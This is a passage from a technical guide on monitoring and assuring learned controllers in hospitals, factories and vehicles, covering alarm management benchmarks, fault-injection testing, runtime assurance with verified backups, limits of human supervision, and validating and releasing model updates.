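Grouping combines flags that have the same cause. If a robot's camera gets dirty, the input check, the activation check and the consistency check may all flag, but the worker needs only one alarm that identifies the camera. Control systems already do something similar after equipment trips. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2010) gives the example of suppressing a low-flow alarm when the pump that drives the flow has tripped, since the operator already knows about the pump. NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022) describes hiding the expected alarms after a trip so that the operator sees only the most relevant ones. Grouping can hide a second fault, so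 the software should log every flag and raise a new alarm if a flag continues after someone has fixed the supposed cause.

Hysteresis means using one threshold to raise an alarm and another to clear it. Suppose the hospital's dew point hovers around 11 °C. With a single threshold, the alarm would switch on and off repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. If the alarm clears only below 10.5 °C, it sounds once. The gap between the two thresholds is the alarm's deadband. According to Siemens, the ISA-18.2 standard recommends starting with a deadband of 1% of the sensor's range and a delay of 60 seconds for temperature, and 5% and 15 seconds for flow. A temperature sensor with a range of 50 °C would get a deadband of 0.5 °C.

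Siemens, which sells alarm software, also cites a study in which delays, together with other changes to the settings, cut the number of alarms by 45–90%. The study doesn't separate the effect of the delays from that of the other changes.

### Benchmarks from the process industries

Refineries and chemical plants have had too many alarms for decades. Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, according to the UK safety regulator HSE's page *Why is alarm management an issue?* Siemens says the operators gave up on the alarm system because it hindered them more than it helped.

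Three documents set out what the industry learned. Dunn and Sands (2020), in *Alarm management questions that everyone asks*, describe ISA-18.2, first published in 2009, and the international standard IEC 62682 as almost the same. EEMUA 191, now in its fourth edition according to EEMUA (2024), is a guideline that also gives some advice on how to meet the requirements. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects their benchmarks, which apply to each operator's console:

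| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms active for a long period, such as a day | Under 5 (ISA and IEC) or under 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Alarms by priority | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | |

At the average rate, an operator has ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover before the next alarm. A flood begins when more than ten alarms occur in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. These separate start and end thresholds are an example of hysteresis.

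The factory camera's raw flags would produce about 180 alarms in ten minutes. The three-frame rule would cut that to about 15, which is still a permanent flood. The hospital gets only three false flags a day, but the target of 144 alarms a day covers every alarm on the console. Fifty learned components with three false alarms a day each would use up that whole allowance.

These benchmarks are rough guides. Chemical Engineering notes that they need further research on operator performance, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises recalibrating them for sites without a large central control room. For example, a hospital technician who also answers calls about broken radiators can probably handle fewer than one alarm every ten minutes.

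### What to do with "model uncertain"

Dunn and Sands define an alarm as a signal to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". HSE says that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. A "model uncertain" message usually fails this test. The operator can't retrain the model, may not know which output is in doubt, and will soon learn that nothing bad happens if they ignore it.

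The message can become an alarm if the team works out what the operator should do. For example, it could read: "The controller can't forecast the humidity in theatre 3. Check the room reading, and set 7 °C if it is above 57%. Respond within ten minutes." If the right action is always to set 7 °C, the PLC should do that automatically and notify the operator afterwards. If no action is needed, the system should log the model's uncertainty without raising an alarm.

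Existing guidance points the same way. An ISA technical report excerpted by GlobalSpec says that notifications from predictive models are often alerts and not alarms, because they lack immediate urgency or because the system can't treat them as alarms. exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm* quotes ISA-18.2's definition of an alert as a notice of an abnormal condition that needs assessment or action but doesn't qualify as an alarm. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) also covers messages to people other than the operator. A hospital might divide its notifications like this:

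| Type | Who receives it | Example | Expected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Duty operator, at once | Dew point above 11 °C for five readings | Set 7 °C, or check the theatres and decide to wait |
| Alert | Duty operator, during the shift | The PLC has replaced the controller's setpoint twice today | Compare the outdoor humidity sensor with a second one |
| Maintenance ticket | Technician | The cooling coil's performance has fallen for three weeks | Inspect and clean the coil |
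| Dashboard | Plant engineers, weekly | Share of decisions with a stated probability below 0.90 | Decide whether the trend needs investigation |

Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization* recommends showing alerts on a separate display so they don't hide urgent alarms. A dashboard works only when someone looks at it, so it doesn't protect anyone at the moment of failure.

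Removing alarms also carries risk. *Alarm management questions that everyone asks* describes reportable incidents that one of its authors saw after a well-known consultancy removed critical alarms during such a review. Before deleting an alarm, a team should check whether any claim in the safety case depends on it.

A team should also be careful not to overestimate how much protection an alarm gives. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, which applies to major hazard sites such as chemical plants, treats the sensor, the alarm and the operator's action as one safety function. If a site claims that this function cuts a risk by more than a factor of ten, meaning that it fails less than once in every ten times it is needed, the function counts as a safety instrumented system and has to meet a much stricter standard. The guidance doesn't cover hospitals, but a factor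 of ten is a sensible limit for them to assume too.

### Testing a monitor before relying on it

Replaying old incidents is the easiest way to test a monitor. Engineers feed it the logged readings in their original order and note when it first raises a flag. They should reserve some incidents for this test, because an incident used to choose the threshold doesn't count as a test. They should also replay a few months of normal operation, including the hottest weeks, to count false alarms.

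Past incidents include only faults that have already happened, so engineers also inject faults. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists biased sensors, wrong timestamps, processing delays, weakened actuators, lost network connections and overheating. The hospital could replay a humid week with the outdoor humidity reading stuck at 40%, then replay it with a slow drift, a five-minute delay or missing values. Each fault should start at several times, since a sensor stuck at 40% on a dry day changes nothing. Changing recorded inputs shows whether the monitor detects the fault, but the team needs a simulator or a supervised test on the real plant to see how the building would have responded.

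A simulator can also create conditions that would be dangerous to create in a real test. He and Schumann covered part of their taxiing aircraft's camera image with a virtual patch of dirt and moved it around. One neural network did well overall but failed when the dirt was in certain places, while a second was worse overall but less sensitive to dirt. A test that kept the patch in one place could easily have missed the first network's failures. Simulated results depend on the simulator's accuracy, so engineers should reproduce a few of the cases physically.

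Testing a monitor on data from a held-out site shows whether it works in a building or factory that its developers haven't seen. A supplier with data from five hospitals can tune the monitor on four, test it on the fifth and repeat this for each hospital. Randomly splitting the pooled readings would inflate the results, as it would have with the runway images. Testing by hospital still gives only five independent cases. Guerin and colleagues stress that results hold only for the model and operating conditions tested, so a new model needs a new test of its monitor.

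The results should include the detection delay as well as the detection rate. Suppose engineers inject 20 faults:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | 18 | 15 |
| Detected too late to act | 6 | 1 |
| Detected in time | 12 | 14 |

Monitor A has the higher detection rate, but Monitor B would prevent more harm. With only 20 faults, the difference between 12 and 14 could easily be due to chance. Even a monitor that caught all 20 in time might miss up to 14% of such faults, by the same reasoning that gives an upper bound on the rate of a failure nobody has seen.

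Late detection is a problem in current robot monitors. *RESCUE* compares each alarm with the recoverability horizon, the last point at which intervening could still save the run. In one test condition, every monitor's alarms came after that point in more than half the runs where the comparison was possible. Alarm timing should also be compared with random timing. For one robot model, an alarm at a random moment would have come too late in about 73% of recoverable failures, and on one set of tasks the *SAFE*-style monitor's timing was no better than random. Another monitor had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, but the estimated cost of intervening on its alarms was still above zero.

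A final test should include the response and continue until the equipment has moved, because a correct flag doesn't help if the PLC doesn't act on the message. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* sorts runs into safe successes, safe failures, unsafe successes and unsafe failures, and divides the safe failures into justified interventions and unnecessary interruptions. Counting only completed tasks would hide unsafe successes, such as a robot delivering a part after brushing past a worker.

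### When the monitor fails

Monitors can fail in ways other than a dead sensor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists gaps in coverage, stale data, wrong thresholds, service interruptions and alert overload, and recommends that engineers specify in advance what happens when a monitor fails.

The hospital's monitor could send the PLC a number that increases by one every minute. If the number stops changing for five minutes, the PLC sets 7 °C and raises an alarm. A "healthy" signal would be less useful, because frozen software may leave it on. The monitor should increase the number only after it has read the sensors and finished its checks, because otherwise the count could continue while the rest of the monitor is stuck.

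A monitor can run normally but have the wrong threshold. To detect this, a hospital can feed the monitor a recorded bad input once a day, marked as a test, and check that the monitor flags it. Unusual silence can also indicate a fault. If the monitor normally raises about three flags a day at independent times, it has only a 0.2% chance of raising none in two days.

If a system falls back whenever its monitor fails, the fallback must itself be safe. The hospital can run at 7 °C for weeks, but a car whose monitor has failed on a motorway can't simply brake, and may have to continue slowly to the next exit. Emergency protection should stay on the machine, so that a robot's force limits still work if the monitor runs on a remote server and the connection drops.

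### The ladder of responses

A monitor's flag can lead to a mild response or a drastic one. From mildest to most drastic, the options are:

| Response | Hospital controller | Robot loading castings |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Record that the stated probability fell to 0.88 | Save the images around a slow grasp |
| Ask for confirmation | Ask the operator to approve a setpoint above 10 °C | Ask a worker whether the part is seated properly |
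| Restrict operation | Limit the setpoint to 8 °C | Halve the speed and handle only one type of part |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | The PLC holds 7 °C | A fixed program returns the arm to its rest position |
| Stop safely | Postpone new operations while the air handlers keep running | Put the casting down, then apply the brakes |

The system doesn't have to try these one at a time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends choosing among them based on how much physical margin is left and how severe the consequences could be. It adds that a high-risk task shouldn't continue unchanged just because nobody has diagnosed the fault yet. If a robot loses its only trustworthy estimate of where a person is, it should slow down or stop before investigating.

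A system that asks people for confirmation needs a default for when nobody answers, and the default should be the more cautious action. Confirmation also suffers from the base-rate problem, because if 11 of every 12 requests concern a correct output, people will learn to press "approve" without looking. It therefore works best when reserved for a few consequential decisions.

Automatic recovery should have a retry limit. A robot that drops a part can try again, but each attempt adds wear and could cause a collision. The robot should call a person after a set number of failed attempts, such as two.

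### Handing over to a backup controller

Runtime assurance is a way to use a controller that nobody can fully verify. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early version called the Simplex architecture. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes a similar arrangement, which He and Schumann summarise. It has an advanced controller, such as a neural network, a simpler backup that engineers have verified, a monitor made of conventional software, and a switch. At each check, the system goes through these steps:

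1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates the worst state the system could reach if the command were applied until the backup could take over.
3. If the backup could still keep the system safe from that state, the switch passes the command on.
4. If it couldn't, the switch gives control to the backup immediately.

The monitor must therefore switch to the backup before the system leaves the set of states from which the backup can recover. This set lies inside the safety limit. Suppose a factory cart moves at 2 m/s towards a wall. Its learned controller can accelerate at up to 1 m/s², the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the switch takes 0.2 seconds, and the backup brakes at 2 m/s². In the worst case, the cart accelerates for 0.3 seconds, covering 0.645 m and reaching 2.3 m/s. Braking then takes 2.3²/(2 × 2) = 1.32 m, so the monitor's threshold must be at least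 1.97 m from the wall. A threshold that allowed only for braking from 2 m/s would be 1 m, and the cart would hit the wall.

If the cart can recover now, and the switch allows only commands after which it could still recover, then it can recover at the next check and at every check after that. This argument for safety doesn't depend on the quality of the neural network, so updating the network doesn't invalidate it. But it requires an accurate distance sensor and brakes that work as specified. If a wet floor halves the braking, the cart needs 3.29 m to stop.

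In the hospital, the backup is the PLC's fixed setpoint of 7 °C, which must take effect at least 15 minutes before a theatre would exceed its humidity limit. The backup also works only within its own operating range. If one chiller is out of service or a coil is dirty, 7 °C may no longer be cold enough, or the plant may not reach it.

#### Switching back and forth

Two controllers that are each safe alone can be unsafe if control alternates between them. Suppose two numbers, x and y, measure how far a machine is from where it should be. At each step, controller A sets x to 2y and y to 0, while controller B sets y to 2x and x to 0. Either controller alone brings both numbers to zero within two steps. But if the machine starts at x = 1 and y = 0 and the controllers alternate, beginning with B, the state goes from (1, 0) to (0, 2), (4, 0) and (0, 8), and the error keeps growing.

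Engineers can prevent frequent or abrupt switching between controllers by setting a minimum time between switches, making the condition for returning to a controller stricter than the condition for leaving it, and changing gradually from one controller's output to the other's. The design by He and Schumann switches to a neural network suited to blurry images only if the blur has lasted 10 seconds and that network hasn't been active in the last 20 seconds. They don't report how well the complete system drove, and they leave the problem of disturbances from switching for future work.

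Such delays should apply only to switching between learned controllers or returning to one. A switch to the verified backup must always be immediate. A plant can delay its return to a learned controller, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends resuming only after someone has resolved the problem and reauthorized the controller.

#### When there is no safe state

Runtime assurance needs a backup that brings the machine to a safe state, and stopping often isn't safe. A two-legged robot falls if its motors switch off, a robot that stops while holding hot metal leaves it hanging, and shutting down a hospital's chillers during surgery would make the operating theatres more dangerous. In such cases, engineers define a minimum-risk condition, the least dangerous state the machine can still reach. Reaching it might mean putting down the load, retreating slowly or supporting a person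 until help arrives.

The minimum-risk condition depends on what the machine is doing, so one backup may not be enough. The system should also avoid starting tasks it couldn't abandon safely. Before a robot lifts a casting, for example, it should confirm that it could still put the casting down if its planner or camera failed.

### Can people supervise the AI?

The most common response to doubts about an AI system is to have a person supervise it. People can notice things that no sensor measures and judge situations that engineers didn't foresee, but experiments have found serious limits to how well they supervise automation.

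Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*, had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while automation watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. Participants also had to catch any faults the automation missed. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, they caught about 33% of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about 82%. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. When people only had to watch the gauges, they did it well whether or not the reliability varied.

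Even the more reliable automation in that experiment missed one fault in eight. An operator whose learned controller errs once in 1,000 decisions gets far less practice at catching errors, and so might well do worse than the participants did. But the participants worked in short simulator sessions with nothing real at stake. The 33% suggests the problem could be large, but a plant shouldn't use it as an estimate for its own staff.

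People also need longer to take over than many designs allow. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control at 70 mph when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and longer on average if they had been reading. A car at that speed covers about 800 m in 25.7 seconds. People react faster in an emergency, but not necessarily better. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold and colleagues warned drivers 5 or 7 seconds before a hazard. Drivers given the shorter warning decided faster but generally drove worse. The time allowed for a takeover should therefore be based on the slow end of the measured range, and takeover tests should record what people did as well as how soon.

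Skills can also fade. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Losing these mental skills is worse for a supervisor, who needs to know what should be happening to detect an AI's error.

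There is some evidence of the same effect with learned components. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study of 1,443 patients was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

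These results are a strong reason not to rely on a person to catch rare, sudden errors while doing other work, but a weaker reason to reject human supervision in general, because the task can be redesigned. In the 1993 experiment, monitoring failed when people also had two other tasks but worked well when it was their only task. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) later found that people caught more failures after the automation had temporarily returned the task to them. A hospital could have its operators choose the chilled-water setpoint themselves for one shift a week, which would also maintain their knowledge of how the building responds.

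The redesign should also give people decisions they have time to make. The PLC should handle anything urgent, and the operator should get a specific question. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says that a handover should give the person the current state, the hazard, the active task, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time left. It also warns that an emergency button is of little use if the operator lacks the information, training or time to use it. The system should record the time of each transfer of control and whether the recipient accepted it, because otherwise each side may expect the other to act.

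Staff can measure whether a redesigned task works in their own plant. The hospital could raise a simulated dew-point alarm once a month, at random times including nights, and record how the operator responds. After 12 drills with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%. The hospital would need 29 successful drills, which would take nearly two and a half years, to show with 95% confidence that operators fail less than once in ten. Until then, it has good reason to keep the PLC's automatic switch to 7 °C.

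## Checking an update to the model

The hospital's thresholds, near-miss counts and operator drills are based on version 3.2 of its learned controller and may no longer apply when the supplier installs version 3.3. Retraining can fix one behaviour and damage another, and monitors fitted to the old version may raise false alarms or miss real errors.

Retraining can break a monitor that uses the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose again that two activations nearly always rise and fall together. Retraining could reverse the signs of the second activation and every weight that uses it without changing the model's outputs. But an ordinary input that used to give (2, 2) would now give (2, −2), so its distance from the old training data would jump from 2.1 to 8.9. With a threshold of 3, the monitor would reject about half of all ordinary inputs.

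Missed errors are harder to notice than a burst of false alarms. Suppose the humidity forecasts of version 3.3 have errors 25% larger than before. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 4% of them would exceed the conformal threshold, up from 1%, but the software would still report a 1% error rate.

### Changes that a version number can miss

New weights are only one kind of update. Several other changes can alter a component's behaviour while its version number stays the same:

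| What changed | Example | Why the number may stay the same | How to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier ships a retrained model file | Somebody forgot to change the number | Hash of the file |
| Data pipeline | A gateway starts averaging humidity over ten minutes | The model file is the same | Hash of the pipeline code; raw and processed values in the log |
| Prompt | Staff reword a language model's instructions | The prompt is outside the software release | Hash of the full prompt |
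| Map | A factory's carts get a map with a new aisle | The map comes from a separate system | Map hash in each decision record |
| Configuration | A technician raises the PLC's upper limit from 12 to 14 °C | The setting is on the PLC | Daily comparison with the approved settings |
| Supplier-hosted model | The supplier moves its service to a new model | The plant calls the service by the same name | Fixed test inputs, sent daily |

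The engineers can keep a release manifest that lists each item the plant itself holds, along with the item's hash. Each decision record can then include a hash of the whole list, which identifies the release and changes whenever an item changes.

Engineers can't hash a hosted model's file, so they have to test its behaviour. Suppose a hospital's engineers send the model the same 50 inputs every morning, and a new model would answer 5% of all inputs differently. The chance that at least one of the 50 answers changes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. New hardware may also change the last digits of an answer, so the check needs a tolerance, such as 0.1 °C. If the model samples its outputs at random, the engineers have to compare many answers statistically.

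AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, can change without a new release. Mirto and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour can drift as its memory changes, so the record should include the memory's contents or a saved copy of them.

A legal software identifier can stay the same when the software changes. UN Regulation No. 156 (UNECE, *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas*, 2021), which governs software updates to vehicles, provides for an identifier, the RXSWIN, for the software an approved system relies on. The manufacturer has to change the RXSWIN only when a software change leads to an extended or new approval, so a retrained pedestrian detector that needs neither can keep the old one. The manufacturer must also record the individual software versions with data such as hashes, and those records are more useful to an investigator than the RXSWIN.

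### Setting the acceptance criteria first

Before testing an update, the team should write down the operating conditions under which it will compare the old and new versions, how much worse the new version may be in each, and who decides whether to release it. A team that sees the test results first can usually find a reason to release.

Suppose a factory tests the old and new versions of its inspection model on the same 20,000 logged castings, whose true condition it knows from X-rays. In the table, "repaired" castings are those that only the new version classified correctly, and "broken" castings are those that only the old version classified correctly.

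| Condition | Castings | Old errors | New errors | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day shift | 13,000 | 130 (1.0%) | 78 (0.6%) | 70 | 18 |
| Dry, night shift | 6,000 | 90 (1.5%) | 60 (1.0%) | 45 | 15 |
| Wet from washing | 1,000 | 20 (2.0%) | 42 (4.2%) | 6 | 28 |
| All | 20,000 | 240 (1.2%) | 180 (0.9%) | 121 | 61 |

The new version makes a quarter fewer errors overall but more than twice as many on wet castings. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase on wet castings. On 34 of them, one version was right and the other wrong, and the old version was right on 28 of those. If the two versions were equally accurate on wet castings, the old one would be right on 28 or more of the 34 in about one in 10,000 tests.

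The choice of groups can hide this. If the factory had combined wet castings with the night shift, errors in the combined group would have fallen from 110 to 102, and the new version would have passed.

The groups should come from the ODD, the safety case, and past incidents and near misses. For a self-driving car, they should include stopped school buses, because Waymo recalled its software in 2025 over how its cars behaved around them. The factory must be able to sort the cases without relying on the model under test. For example, the washing machine's log is a good way to identify wet castings. The list should be short, because every extra group increases the chance that a harmless update fails the check.

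An unclear result should count against the new version. If a group has n castings, of which b are broken and c repaired, the change in its error rate and the standard error of that change are

d = (b − c)/n and SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The factory might require d + 1.645 × SE to be below 0.5 percentage points in every group, so that the data rule out a larger increase in the error rate with 95% confidence. On the night shift, d is −0.5 points and SE is 0.13, so the upper bound is −0.3 and the group passes. For wet castings the bound is 3.2 points, so the group fails. A test with only 100 wet castings, in which the update corrected one error and introduced another, would also fail. The error rate would be unchanged, but the bound would be 2.3 points, so the factory would need to test more wet castings before deciding.

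The factory could add wet castings to the training data and retrain, or use the new version only on dry castings. The second option is quicker but requires maintaining two versions and their monitors. The factory should also set separate limits for missed cracks and wrongly rejected castings, since a missed crack is usually worse.

### Replay and shadow mode

The casting test is a replay, so it is inexpensive and puts nobody at risk. It is fair only if the supplier kept the replayed cases out of training. If the supplier retrained the hospital's controller because of the humid afternoon, the training data may include that afternoon. A sensible setpoint for decision 173 would then be weak evidence that the update works, and replaying other humid afternoons would be a better test.

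The hospital also learns less from a replay than the factory does, because its logged outcomes result from the old version's setpoints. Where the two versions choose nearly the same setpoint, the logged outcome applies to both. If the setpoints differ by more than 1 °C in 400 of 28,800 decisions, the engineers can examine those 400 with a simulator or a physical model.

The next step is shadow mode, in which the new version runs on live inputs but its outputs are only logged. The old version stays in control. Shadow mode tests the live data pipeline, the current sensors and the computing load, which a replay may not. It could reveal that a sensor and the new preprocessing code use different units, or that the new version sometimes takes too long to respond. The shadow copy should have no connection that would let it send commands to the PLC.

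Shadow mode can't show what happens when the new version responds to the effects of its own actions. Suppose version 3.3 raises the setpoint by 1.5 °C for every 1 °C rise in the return water, and the return water warms by 0.8 °C for every 1 °C rise in the setpoint. In shadow mode, a disturbance of 0.1 °C in the return water makes the new version propose a setpoint 0.15 °C higher, but the old version is still in control and ignores the disturbance, which fades. If the new version were in control, the higher setpoint would warm the return water by 0.12 °C, and the disturbance would keep growing.

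With the new version in control, that 0.15 °C rise in the setpoint warms the return water by 0.12 °C, and the controller raises the setpoint again. The return water's deviation grows by a factor of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 each round. After 19 rounds, the deviation is 3.2 °C and the setpoint has risen from 7 °C to 11.8 °C. This takes less than five hours if each round lasts 15 minutes. A good simulator that lets the model's outputs change its later inputs would reveal the problem, so the hospital should run one before the new version takes control.

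Self-driving cars have a similar problem. If the old version is driving and doesn't brake before a crossing where the new version would have, the new version soon receives data from a situation it would have avoided. Other drivers would also have reacted to the braking. The new version's later outputs may therefore look worse or better than they would on the road, so the comparison is most reliable just after the two versions' outputs first differ.

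This matters much less for a camera that inspects castings, because accepting one casting doesn't change the picture of the next. The main problem there is missing ground truth. If the old version rejects a casting and the factory melts it down without testing it, nobody can tell whether the new version was right to accept it.

### Releasing to part of the plant

A model that passes these tests should first control a small part of the plant or fleet, while the rest keeps the old version for comparison. The two groups have to run at the same time because weather, materials and staff change over time.

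Suppose a manufacturer has 50 inspection stations and installs the new version on five chosen at random. A cleaner batch of castings then arrives, and wrong rejections at the other 45 stations fall from 10 to 7 per 1,000 castings. At the five updated stations they fall only from 10 to 8, so the update seems to have made those stations worse than they would have been.

If the five stations inspected 50,000 castings and the others 450,000, the new version wrongly rejected 400 castings, compared with 350 expected at the control group's rate. That gap is about 2.4 standard errors, so a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If one badly lit station caused most of the 400, the evidence is much weaker, so the team should also look at each station's results. A team that checks the results every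 day needs a sequential test.

Machines running an update can affect the control group. For example, if a new version makes some of a factory's carts drive more slowly, they may block carts running the old version in the same aisle and make the old version look worse.

The hospital has only one chilled-water plant, so it can't test the old and new versions on separate plants. It could choose at random which version to run each day and compare days with similar weather. The building stores heat and moisture overnight, so the engineers should leave the first few hours after each switch out of the comparison.

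The release can widen in steps, for example from five stations to 15 and then to all 50. Each step should last long enough to include the difficult conditions. Small releases can't rule out rare failures. If a particular failure doesn't occur in 50,000 castings, the 3/n rule implies only that its rate is probably below about 1 in 17,000. Monitoring therefore has to continue after the last station switches.

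Before releasing an update, the team should also test rolling back to the old model. The old model works only with its own preprocessing, configuration and monitor thresholds, so the team should store all of these with it, restore everything once and time how long that takes. The team should also write down the criteria for rolling back and the name of someone who can make that decision at night.

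UN Regulation No. 156 requires a vehicle that receives over-the-air updates to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if an update fails or is interrupted, and to have enough power to do so. The requirement doesn't cover a worse model that installs correctly, so manufacturers need a separate plan for that. Restoring the previous version brings back the fault that the update was meant to repair. If version 3.3 fails in the hospital on a humid day, the PLC's fixed setpoint of 7 °C may be a better choice than version 3.2.

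### Refitting the monitors

Some monitors survive an update unchanged because their limits don't come from the model:

| Monitor | What to do after an update |
|---|---|
| ODD limits and the dew-point alarm | Keep the limits |
| Input statistics | Recalculate if the training data changed |
| Activation distances and boxes | Rebuild from the new version's activations |
| Confidence and conformal thresholds | Recalculate from the new version's results on labelled cases |
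| Usual rate of overrides and flags | Compare with the old baseline, then record a new one |
| Safety performance indicators | Keep the thresholds and start a new count |

Most of the refitting can happen before the release, using outputs from the replay and shadow mode. The labelled cases may be the bottleneck, because conformal prediction needs at least 99 of them to give a finite threshold at a 1% error target. Until the hospital has enough cases, it could limit the new version's setpoints to 8 °C.

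After an update, the team should explain any change in the override and flag rates before recording a new baseline. If the PLC overrode 1% of the old version's setpoints and overrides 4% of the new version's, a team that records the baseline first will treat 4% as normal. The team should also repeat the fault-injection tests with the new version.

### Components that learn in operation

A component that adjusts itself every hour is, in effect, releasing an update every hour. Nobody can run the full procedure that often, so the system needs limits on how far the component may change. One limit is

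‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ δ,

where θ₀ is the list of parameters in the last approved version, θₜ is the current list, and the left side is the distance between them. The limit has to apply to the total change. If it restricted only each day's change, a controller that shifted its setpoints by 0.01 °C a day could still shift them by 3.65 °C in a year.

The distance between two versions' parameters is a poor measure of how differently they behave. Reversing the sign of an activation changes many parameters without changing any outputs, while a small change to a sensitive parameter could alter every setpoint. The hospital should therefore also limit how much the outputs change, for example by requiring that on 1,000 fixed inputs, every setpoint be within 0.5 °C of the approved version's.

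The system should also save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every night. If each decision record includes the checkpoint used, engineers can replay the decision and restore the last checkpoint that worked.

The engineers should then run the same test on every checkpoint, using cases with known answers that the component never learns from. The test set should cover all seasons. A controller that learns all winter may get better at handling winter days but worse at handling humid summer afternoons, and recent results wouldn't show this until summer. A fixed test can also become outdated, for example after the hospital replaces its cooling coils, so the engineers should compare its results with those on recent cases. They should add new cases as a separate set, because replacing old ones would make the scores impossible to compare over time.

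A monitor that uses a component's recent performance as its baseline can miss gradual deterioration. Suppose a monitor raises a flag when the day's error rate is more than 0.5 percentage points above the average of the previous 30 days. The error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.02 points a day. The 30-day average lags by 15.5 days, so after a month the gap stays at 15.5 × 0.02 = 0.31 points, and the monitor never raises a flag. After a year, the error rate is 8.3%. A monitor with a fixed baseline of 1% would have raised a flag on day 26.

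Established assurance methods offer limited help with models that keep learning in operation. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about learned components, focuses on development and doesn't fully address learning in operation. Most plants will find it simpler to let a copy of the model learn in the background and put that copy through the release procedure every month or so. This delays adaptation by a few weeks, but operators always know which model is in control.

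### How rules handle change

UN Regulation No. 156 mainly regulates the manufacturer's process. A manufacturer needs a certified software update management system, and the certificate lasts at most three years. For each update, the manufacturer must determine whether the update affects an approved system, adds or changes a function, or means that earlier test results no longer apply. The manufacturer must also trace effects on other systems, check compatibility with the target vehicles, and record that the update passed verification and validation. Authorities periodically review these decisions, especially when a manufacturer has chosen not to report an update. India's AIS 190 takes a similar approach, and ICAT's *Interpretation Manual AIS 190 SUMS* (2024) says manufacturers should assess direct and indirect effects on approved systems.

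This works well when engineers can trace what a change affects, but less well for a retrained model, which may behave differently on any input. The regulation doesn't require a comparison with the old version or separate results for each operating condition. The factory's inspection model could have passed a validation that measured only its average performance.

Regulators are still working out how approvals should identify updated software. In May 2026, the UN working group on the subject listed how to number approvals for software updates as one of its open questions, according to documents summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

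In the US, a medical device manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and their risks. Once the regulator has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Mirto and colleagues report that the US guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices is final, but the guidance on managing these devices over their whole life is still a draft. Under NHS guidance in the UK, manufacturers can't deploy a planned significant change until the approved body overseeing the device has ratified it.

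A change plan is useful because the manufacturer commits to its tests before it has a result to defend, but the plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw. The hospital could write a similar plan into its supplier's contract. The supplier might be free to retrain the model on newer data if the inputs and setpoint range stay the same and the model passes its tests for every weather group. The supplier would need the hospital's agreement to add an input, widen the range or let the model learn in operation.

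Functional-safety documents for AI also cover changes after release. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, has a clause on operation that covers field data, periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument, and retraining, re-validation, re-approval and redeployment. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 requires any modified AI system to be re-approved before it returns to operation. The safety requirements may need to change as well as the model, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), which applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates a battery's charge.

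The ISO/PAS 8800 requirement is stricter than the RXSWIN rule because it applies to every modification. But it is a specification, not a law, and ISO states that the range of AI uses makes detailed requirements impossible. Each project has to build its own safety argument, including the limits for each operating condition.

An equivalent for buildings and factories will take longer. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to set requirements for AI in safety functions across industries. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a project. The published scope of Part 1 doesn't mention changes after release. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. An earlier technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence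 — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes methods and risk factors but doesn't set requirements.

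## Monitoring in buildings and factories

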